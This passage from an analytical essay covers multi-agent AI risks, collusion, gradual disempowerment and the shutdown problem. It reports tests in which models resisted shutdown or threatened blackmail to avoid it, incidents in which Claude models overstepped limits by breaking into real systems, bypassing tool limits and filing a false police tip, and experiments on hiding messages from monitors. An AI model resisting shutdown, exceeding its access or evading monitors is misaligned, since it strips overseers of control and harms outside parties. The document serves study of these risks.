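where "team" is 1 for an organization and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The difference between an organization and a single agent is then β₁ for the older model and β₁ + β₃ for the newer one. The table gives these differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
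|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap between single agents and organizations almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task, but so did most of the organization's advantage in business value. In the news task, the gap stayed the same because single agents and organizations became more ethical by the same amount. A company can't tell from tests of a single agent which of these results it will get.

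Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a group, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations did worse at business than single agents. The finding is therefore a warning about some combinations of model and task, and the models in the study are now old.

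The organization's structure had surprisingly little effect. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different chains of command, roles and contact lists. The number of agents with prompts encouraging them to ignore ethics mattered most. Adding even a few of these agents lowered the ethics score without a matching gain in business value. The paper's introduction says that simple interventions based on review didn't close the gap, but it gives no results for them.

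### Divided work without independent critics

The organizations in this study had the division of labour that open agency calls for, but few of its checks. Each used a single model for all its agents, so the reviewers were likely to share the blind spots of the agents they reviewed. The software team's reviewers also had their own parts of the job to do. The consultancy had no critic that could send a proposal back, and it produced only one proposal rather than several to choose from. No person looked at the work before it was finished.

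The study therefore counts strongly against the idea that splitting a job into limited tasks by itself makes AI safer. Drexler never held that view, since he warned that services are not inherently safe, but a company could easily take it from a diagram of his proposal. Independent critics who read the whole plan might have noticed that the news team's documentation contradicted its ranking rule, but the study did not test this.

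Human choice might have helped less than Drexler's supporters would hope. The bank in the lending scenario asked for strategies that it could defend against claims of predatory lending. An executive who wrote that request might well read both proposals and pick the harmful one. The single agent's refusal protected the customers, but open agency has no obvious place for such a refusal because it is mainly designed to protect the people in charge from their AI systems. To the managers, a model that refuses to draft a plan looks like a failed proposer, and they can get a plan from another one.

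The drug company could keep some of this protection by recording every refusal and the reasons for it, and sending the record to someone outside the project who can stop it. It should also copy the important constraints into each task. An agent told only to cut the cost of the reactor by 10 per cent may remove a pressure valve if the ban on cutting safety equipment appeared only in the original brief.

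## Collectives of agents that nobody designed as a whole

The drug company can copy its constraints into every task it gives its own agents, but it can't do that for the agents of the steel supplier, the trial contractor or the bank, because they take their instructions from other firms. All of these agents still respond to each other, and together they may produce a result that none of their owners wanted.

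In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised the asking price of a biology textbook to $24 million by repeatedly responding to each other's prices, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues recount in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). This can happen if one bot always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, while the other always charges 25 per cent more because its owner has better reviews. Either rule would be sensible if the other seller were a person, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, each round, so a $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds.

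### When a group has aims of its own

Two multiplication rules would explain why the textbook became expensive, so there is no need to suppose that the pair of bots wanted that result. Firms are harder to explain this way. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A firm can meet these conditions through its records, its strategy and its staff.

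List thinks group agency is real, not just a figure of speech. Economists predict firms' behaviour by treating them as profit maximisers, and some theories of international relations treat states as rational players. List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, we have a reason to believe it has them, though a provisional one, since a better theory might later do without them. Pedestrians on a street aren't a group agent, because ascribing a goal to them as a group explains nothing. Workers on strike aren't one either, even though they act together, because the agents are still the individual workers.

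Sometimes the aims and beliefs of a firm's members have no coherent summary. This counts against the sceptical reply that the firm's own aims and beliefs merely summarise those of its members. Suppose the drug company, its trial contractor and its bank each send an agent to a committee to decide what to do with the half-built plant, and the committee votes on three statements.

| Agent | The drug caused the liver damage | If it did, the plant should close | The plant should close |
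|---|---|---|---|
| Company's agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor's agent | Yes | No | No |
| Bank's agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A committee of agents can reach inconsistent judgments by majority vote even when each agent's own answers are consistent. For example, the majority might accept that a drug caused damage and that a plant should close if it did, but vote to keep the plant open. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure for deciding connected questions like these can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of judgments if it accepts any consistent views from the members, gives each member equal weight and treats every statement alike.

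The committee therefore cannot follow the majority on every statement and stay consistent. It could vote only on the first two statements and deduce the third, but then it would close the plant even though two of its three members disagree. The same method can produce a decision that every member opposes. Suppose the trial should resume if and only if the dose is low enough, the clinics test often enough and the liver damage heals. Each of the three agents doubts a different condition, so all three oppose resuming. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so the committee resumes the trial.

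Testing the three agents separately would have shown that they all wanted to keep the trial stopped. The company also has to know the committee's procedure to predict what the committee will do.

A looser network may look like an agent without being one. Suppose the builder, the steel supplier and the bank all earn more when the plant reaches its next milestone. The builder's agent offers a new design when an inspector objects to the drains, the bank's agent extends the loan when money runs short, and the supplier's agent offers a time-limited discount when the managers hesitate. An observer could predict all this quite well by assuming that the network wants to finish the plant, or by knowing only how the three firms get paid. On List's argument, the fact that the payments are enough to predict the behavior counts against calling the network an agent.

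If the network has only a shared incentive, the company can change the network's behaviour by changing the payments. If it also has a common memory, a budget and a standing goal, it may find new members to replace any that leave. *Box inversion hypothesis* describes this as an inversion of the older worry that unwanted agents will form inside a single system. People who picture a set of services instead have to consider "super-agents" that form out of the services.

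### General capability from partial agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. They argue that AGI might first appear as a patchwork of agents that each lack some of the necessary skills. Most safety methods assume instead that one developer will build AGI and can test it before release.

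In their example, a group of four agents can produce a financial report even if none of them could do so alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

Collectives of agents that nobody designed as a whole will probably form because the strongest models cost too much for most jobs. A firm with a million invoices to sort will use a cheap model if it is good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to a suitable one. Shared protocols make the agents easier to combine. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets them communicate with each other.

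How fast the network grows depends largely on how much it costs to connect agents and reorganise work around them. The network stays sparse if that remains expensive, but it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards if that becomes cheap. Its capabilities could also jump suddenly, because the skills may already be spread across the network when someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at combining them. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack.

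Nobody would release a patchwork AGI on a particular day, so people could fail to notice it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but no member can do alone, and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call an "intelligence core". If general capability arrives gradually, trends in these measures will be more useful than a fixed threshold.

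### What single models could do by late 2026

The argument relies partly on the limits of single models. Tomašev and colleagues judged that no model at the time came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts.

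That figure soon became outdated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. These were about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports METR's findings that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

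Single models still had weaknesses. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A patchwork of models can make up for such weaknesses only if some member has the missing skill. If every available model has poor judgement about which research is worth doing, connecting a thousand of them may not fix that.

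Tomašev and colleagues allow for a weaker kind of patchwork AGI, in which agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow tasks. Such a network might pay a liver specialist to read one scan for a clinical trial without explaining the trial's purpose.

The forecast that general capability will appear in networks before single models therefore looks much less likely than it did in 2025. The argument from cost still holds, because a model that can do everything may be an expensive way to do simple tasks such as sorting invoices. Agents also differ in what they are permitted to do, as well as in what they are able to do. Even the most capable model can't read a hospital's records or spend a bank's money without permission. A network whose members hold different permissions can do things that none of them could do alone, even if they all run on the same general model.

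Tomašev and colleagues say that networks of individually general systems may need similar governance, though the safeguards might then be weaker. They hope to govern a patchwork by regulating the visible dealings between its parts, which is easier than understanding what happens inside a neural network like GPT-6 Astra. This works best if no agent can do anything dangerous on its own.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

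Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of such networks by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people need them to compete.

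To test miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The failures were partly due to the test's design, since the researchers chose conventions that clash. A short message between the cars could have prevented most of them, so the result matters mainly where agents have no time to communicate. The researchers expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

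One cited example of conflict is GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Taking slightly too much can be enough to cause a collapse. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, which double every year up to that limit, and five agents fish there. If each takes 10 tonnes a year, the 50 tonnes left grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes at the start of the second year and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents try to take 60 and empty the lake. In GovSim, agents that saw another take too much often took more themselves.

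Evidence of collusion between algorithms comes from the German petrol market, where stations began in 2017 to adopt software that sets prices using past prices, competitors' prices and the weather. Adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28 per cent where two stations competed, and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms adapted their prices to collude. The software was much simpler than a language model, and its owners did not have to agree on anything.

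Language models can also communicate secretly. In another experiment, researchers told one model to hide a message for a second model while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18 per cent. The experiment measured how well models can do this when instructed, not how often agents would do it on their own. Some conditions that Drexler thought would help prevent collusion, such as limited communication channels, are also hard to impose on agents that belong to other people.

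Hammond and colleagues list emergent agency as one risk factor for these failures. Emergent agency occurs when a collective has abilities or goals that its members lack. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Similarly, one system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals might together develop a new poison. Emergent goals are harder to identify than emergent abilities. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that each try to increase engagement or filter out unpopular posts, but together shift users' politics in one direction.

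These examples don't include a measured case of a dangerous emergent goal. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents and called the subject speculative. The AI organizations that behaved worse than single agents aren't evidence of emergent goals, because researchers designed each organization and gave it a goal.

### Four layers of defence

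Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with each other in a market partly sealed off from the outside world, where people define and monitor every channel in or out. Someone has to design the market, but not the collective as a whole. They also propose four layers of defence for the market.

The first is the market's own rules, one of which would charge agents for adding redundant text to a shared database. Software would compare each new entry with the existing ones, and an agent adding text that is 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee. This requires a reliable estimate of what information is worth, and the researchers accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable. In the drug trial, for example, a second clinic's report of liver damage may look almost identical to the first, and the fee would discourage the confirmation that the managers need.

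Another rule would require an agent to deposit a bond before taking on a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. The less often the overseer catches misconduct, the larger the bond must be. Suppose cheating on a steel contract would earn the agent's owner £100,000, and the overseer catches one cheat in five. If the owner keeps the £100,000 even when the agent is caught, the bond must exceed £500,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Many small firms couldn't afford to lock up that much. The rule also fails if the overseer shares the cheating agent's blind spots or the agent can manipulate it.

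The second layer sets safety standards for each agent. Before entering the market, an agent must show that it can resist manipulation, that authorised people can interrupt it, and that it runs inside its own restricted environment. Certifiers would have to repeat their tests as attacks and testing methods improve.

Monitoring is the third layer. Software would map which agents deal with each other and look for a possible intelligence core, or for circular payments and other signs of collusion. The map is useful only if the monitors can tell which agents are the same, since owners can copy, delete and restart them. Agents may also learn to stay just below any fixed limit that triggers an inspection, so the researchers recommend changing the limits and keeping them secret from the agents. Even a good map could miss the kind of collusion found at the petrol stations, where each algorithm could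 track its rivals' prices without dealing with them.

The fourth layer is institutions outside the market, including courts, regulators and insurers. An insurer could charge more to cover an agent with weak controls, or refuse to cover it and so keep it out of any market that requires insurance. Insurers would need enough records of past failures to estimate the risks.

Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers will be robust together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. I doubt this condition would hold, because several defences depend on the same register linking each agent to a legally responsible owner. Someone who could register agents under false names could abandon a bad reputation, trade with themselves unnoticed and leave injured parties with nobody to sue. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, might capture the central infrastructure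 for their own ends.

They also describe a problem with sealing off the market. The agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so is a possible route for harm. People could approve each important action, but only until there are too many requests to handle. Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so owners may prefer a market with fewer rules, or no organised market at all.

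### Networks in use in 2026

How many of these defences are feasible depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A single organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The four layers suit a market with common rules. On the open internet, a company can check the agents it deals with and restrict its own, but it can't make a stranger's agent post a bond.

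Reid and colleagues also asked people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and AI start-ups how they used agents in mid-2026. Their organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent often started several others to do parts of a job. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow roles, such as processing documents or answering questions from a handbook. When one of these agents passed a case to another, it usually passed on everything it had received, and often only one agent was active at a time.

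These conversations offer little sign of a patchwork AGI forming inside ordinary businesses, but they covered only a selection of firms in a fast-changing field, so dense networks could exist elsewhere. The firms avoided many of the dangers of multi-agent systems by giving up some of the flexibility that would make such systems useful.

Unplanned contact was more common. Agents working for different employees could affect each other through a shared calendar, document or piece of code. Members of the public had also begun to use broad, highly autonomous agents such as OpenClaw, and some of these agents were using company services as customers. Their owners don't need approval from a risk department, so if large networks of agents with many owners do form, they may well start with consumers.

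### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of a society full of AI agents even if every agent did what its owner asked. *Box inversion revisited* describes an older form of this worry, in which a growing ecosystem of AI services and automated companies gradually pushes people aside. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops it into an argument about the economy, culture and the state.

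The argument starts from the fact that these systems serve human interests fairly well at present. People steer them deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to steer. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and as customers.

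If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, companies will need far fewer workers, and people without wages will have less to spend. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages will have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI systems may also produce much of what people read and watch, which could make it harder for people to organise. Each change can reinforce the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money influencing laws and public opinion, and the new laws may help them replace more people.

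No one has to intend the result. Competition pushes firms to drop human approval, as Gwern argued. Young people may see little point in spending years learning a skill that a machine will soon have, which would leave fewer people able to do the work and give employers another reason to automate it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become richer while losing influence. Suppose people receive 60 per cent of all income, their income grows by 2 per cent a year, and the economy grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years they are 81 per cent richer, but their share has fallen to about 6 per cent. Most economic activity then responds to something other than what they want to buy. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

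One objection is that machines don't keep the profits because people own the companies. That might leave a small group of owners with enormous power, which would be a different problem. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may not be able to follow decisions made at such speed and scale, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. This reply is only partly convincing, because an owner who doesn't understand a company can still sell it or close it, as long as the law and the company's systems allow that.

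The argument about the state also has a partial counterexample in Norway, which has drawn a large income from oil without taking away its citizens' votes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show whether a state that hardly needed its citizens would still answer to them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe always makes the problem worse, whereas real societies also push back. People interpret a new technology, argue about it, form movements and sometimes fight. They also react to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of being replaced could therefore produce strikes, bans or a political upheaval long before AI systems had replaced most workers. Jedlička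 doesn't find this reassuring, since the conflict could itself do great damage.

Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people might turn to the state or to public opinion for protection, but the same economic pressures would be acting on both. Countries and companies that held back could also lose ground to those that didn't. This explains why resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that it would fail everywhere, and Jedlička is right that the argument needs more than a list of reinforcing pressures.

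People would have more power to resist early in the process than late. Strikes work because employers need workers, and consumer boycotts work because companies need their customers' money. Both are available now but would weaken at each stage. A movement that began early could use them to win lasting legal rights, such as a share of AI profits or a veto over certain decisions. One that waited until most wages had disappeared would have to rely on votes and on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

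## Stopping and correcting AI systems

People keep some influence over AI as long as they can stop a system that is doing harm and change what it does next. A unitary agent has to accept correction or at least be unable to prevent it. With AI services, a customer who dislikes one can cancel it and buy another. On the persona view, accepting correction is a trait of the character, so it may vary with the training and the prompt. In an open agency, someone has to notice the problem and have the authority to change the plan. A network of agents with many owners may have nobody in that position.

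### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate or help attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or tell someone that they have broken. It must ensure that people can correct or stop any new systems it builds.

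The shutdown problem is one small part of making AI systems correctable. The aim is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, and otherwise does its job well. This is easy with a simple program but hard when the agent can disable the button, talk people out of pressing it, or build a successor that has no button.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down can remove its incentive to manipulate its managers, but only if the reward is the right size. Suppose the agent running the kidney-drug project expects a score of 10 if it carries on, and the managers are as likely as not to press the shutdown button. A misleading report would cut that chance to 10 per cent but lower the agent's score by one point if it carries on. If shutting down scores 4, honesty has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and the misleading report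 has one of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If shutting down scores 16, honesty gives 13, but the agent can get 15.3 by frightening the managers into pressing the button 90 per cent of the time, with the same one-point loss if it carries on. Honesty gives the highest expected score only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range shrinks towards 10 as the loss from manipulation gets smaller. The right reward also changes whenever the project's prospects do.

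Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Such an agent won't give up any reward to influence the button, but in the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, it won't give up any to keep the button useful either. For example, if it writes the software for the cranes at the plant, it won't accept even a minute's delay to make the cranes obey a shutdown order.

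The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the coin is 5. The agent could instead build a device that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. It considers only the case where the button stays unpressed, and in that case the coin has landed heads, so it values the device at 10. An agent like this would arrange its own shutdown after any bad news, perhaps by doing something alarming so that people press the button.

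Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions. They also advised against simply adding penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to deceive would search for methods that the penalties don't cover.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to design an agent that would want its off switch to work. The agent tries to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The person's decision to switch it off gives the agent information about what is good for them, which a power cut would not.

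Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The agent's options are then worth

act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

defer to someone who always judges rightly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

defer to someone who errs 40 per cent of the time: 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2

An agent benefits from deferring to a perfect judge because the person blocks bad actions and allows good ones. If the person errs 40 per cent of the time, the agent has no incentive to defer, and if the person errs more often, it does better by ignoring them. An agent that is 95 per cent sure the action is good would lose its incentive once the person erred more than 5 per cent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an agent benefits from deferring only if the person errs less often than the agent expects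 to err itself. A more confident agent therefore needs more accurate overseers to keep its incentive to defer, whether or not its confidence is justified.

An AI system is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. They analyzed only one simple pattern of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

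*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even when its overseer is perfectly rational and wants the same thing, if the two see different parts of the situation. For example, an agent that has seen good test results for a reactor might expect a manager who has seen only an alarming summary to stop the work. Some measures that should reduce this problem can make it worse.

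The agent also has to be uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants are more satisfying, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more hopeful that agents will stop when asked. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent that cares about human wishes has a reason to comply with a request to stop, and an urgent request gives it a second reason because it is evidence that something is badly wrong. Thorstad argues that the theorems predicting resistance to shutdown leave out such requests. This criticism is fair, but people most need an off switch when an agent cares about them less than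 they thought.

### Indifference to the time of shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a safeguard meant to work even for that agent. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the person who can't rank law against music.

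Outside simple games, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it will stop, and any action leaves some chance of early and late shutdown. An expected utility maximiser values an action at

Σ p(length | action) × u(action | length)

and so has a reason to make the more valuable lengths more likely. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with POST preferences instead maximises

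Σ u(action | length)

The agent's choices no longer depend on the probability of each length, so it gains nothing by changing that probability. Even if it wanted only paperclips, it wouldn't spend resources to avoid shutdown. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die, and who might still save for retirement.

Such a person might also be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns a further $100 if it survives to the next step. It survives 99 per cent of the time if it works and 1 per cent if it steals, so working brings in $100 on average and stealing $3. The agent still steals, because stealing pays a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. That is a reasonable answer for a $2 theft but a poor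 one for harm that can't be undone.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way in small grids, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. They shrink the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length of life:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. The coin's value is c, and m is the most the agent could collect in a life of this length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long life twice gets 0.9 times the usual reward if it chooses the long life again and 1.11 times if it chooses the short one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it learns to choose at random.

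On a scale where 1 means choosing short and long lives equally often, two types of agent averaged 0.75 and 0.77 in grids they had not seen before. A language model that chose between written options scored 0.96. The grid agents also scored 11 and 18 per cent higher for usefulness than ordinary agents. However, this measure compares the coins an agent collects with the most available in the length it chose. If the short life offers 2 coins and the long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time and collects every available coin gets the highest usefulness score. Yet it averages only 51 coins, when it could get 100 by always choosing the long life. Thorstad objects that this loss can be arbitrarily large, and considers it a lot to give up for safety.

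A company might accept some of this loss. For example, an agent with these preferences would make no special effort to renew the contract for its servers, but the managers can do that. A more serious limitation is that Thornley's proposal covers only shutdown, not the rest of corrigibility, such as accepting changes and repairing safety measures. The agent might also still work against people who obstruct it without shutting it down.

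### Shutdown tests since 2025

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known tests of real models, and Thorstad reviews their results. Schlatter's team gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got past the shutdown to answer more problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs.

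Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions for three leading models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen. The resistance disappeared, including when they told the model it was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it and it would be wiped. A model that valued its own survival would have had the most reason to resist in that case.

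In a 2025 test, a model's behaviour looked more like self-preservation. A Claude 4 model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, which would mean the model was playing a familiar character. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in the original tests.

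In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven more recent models. They took records of programming work, cut each off partway through, inserted a request to stop and observed the model's response. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Overall, models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests based on software repairs, 3.6 per cent of those based on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent of those based on developers' recorded sessions.

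The table gives results for the command-line tasks. For the last column, the researchers planted a stop request in data the model was reading, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check available | Failed to stop, with no check available | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
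| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to check who sent a request, those that readily obeyed their operator also tended to obey strangers. A company that wants its agents to stop on command therefore has to give them a reliable way to tell whether the command is genuine. But a check isn't always enough, since 61 per cent of the failures to stop in the recorded sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

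When models explained why they had not complied, they often said that the request was suspicious, that the task came first or that they wanted to finish work that was nearly done. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry. Models gave no explanation for about half the failures in the software repairs, and the reasons they did give may not be the real ones.

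Researchers disagree about what such tests show. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can arise in some models and be hard to remove. Thorstad replies that their evidence comes from a single task in which carrying on did no harm, and that the resistance that remained after clear instructions came mostly from Grok 4. Many of the failures look like overeagerness to finish the task. In all three of Biyani and colleagues' settings, models were most likely to stop when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which removed the reason to finish it.

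However, eagerness to finish a task and self-preservation are compatible explanations. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will resist shutdown in order to finish its task, even if it has no fear of death. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The tests don't show an agent protecting itself for the sake of later tasks. This difference matters because clear instructions and cancelling the task seem to prevent most of the resistance that comes from eagerness to finish, but they might only teach an agent with longer plans to wait.

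### Unintended actions on real websites

Models have also overstepped when nobody was testing their response to a stop order. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the exercise. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran the exercise from earlier points.

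A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from the company's tests and everyday internal work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

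Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but two months passed before anyone detected and reported the incident. A perfectly obedient model would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

### Developers' rules on human control

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The last requirement covers the kind of behaviour Anthropic reported a few weeks later. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to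 guide development from 2027.

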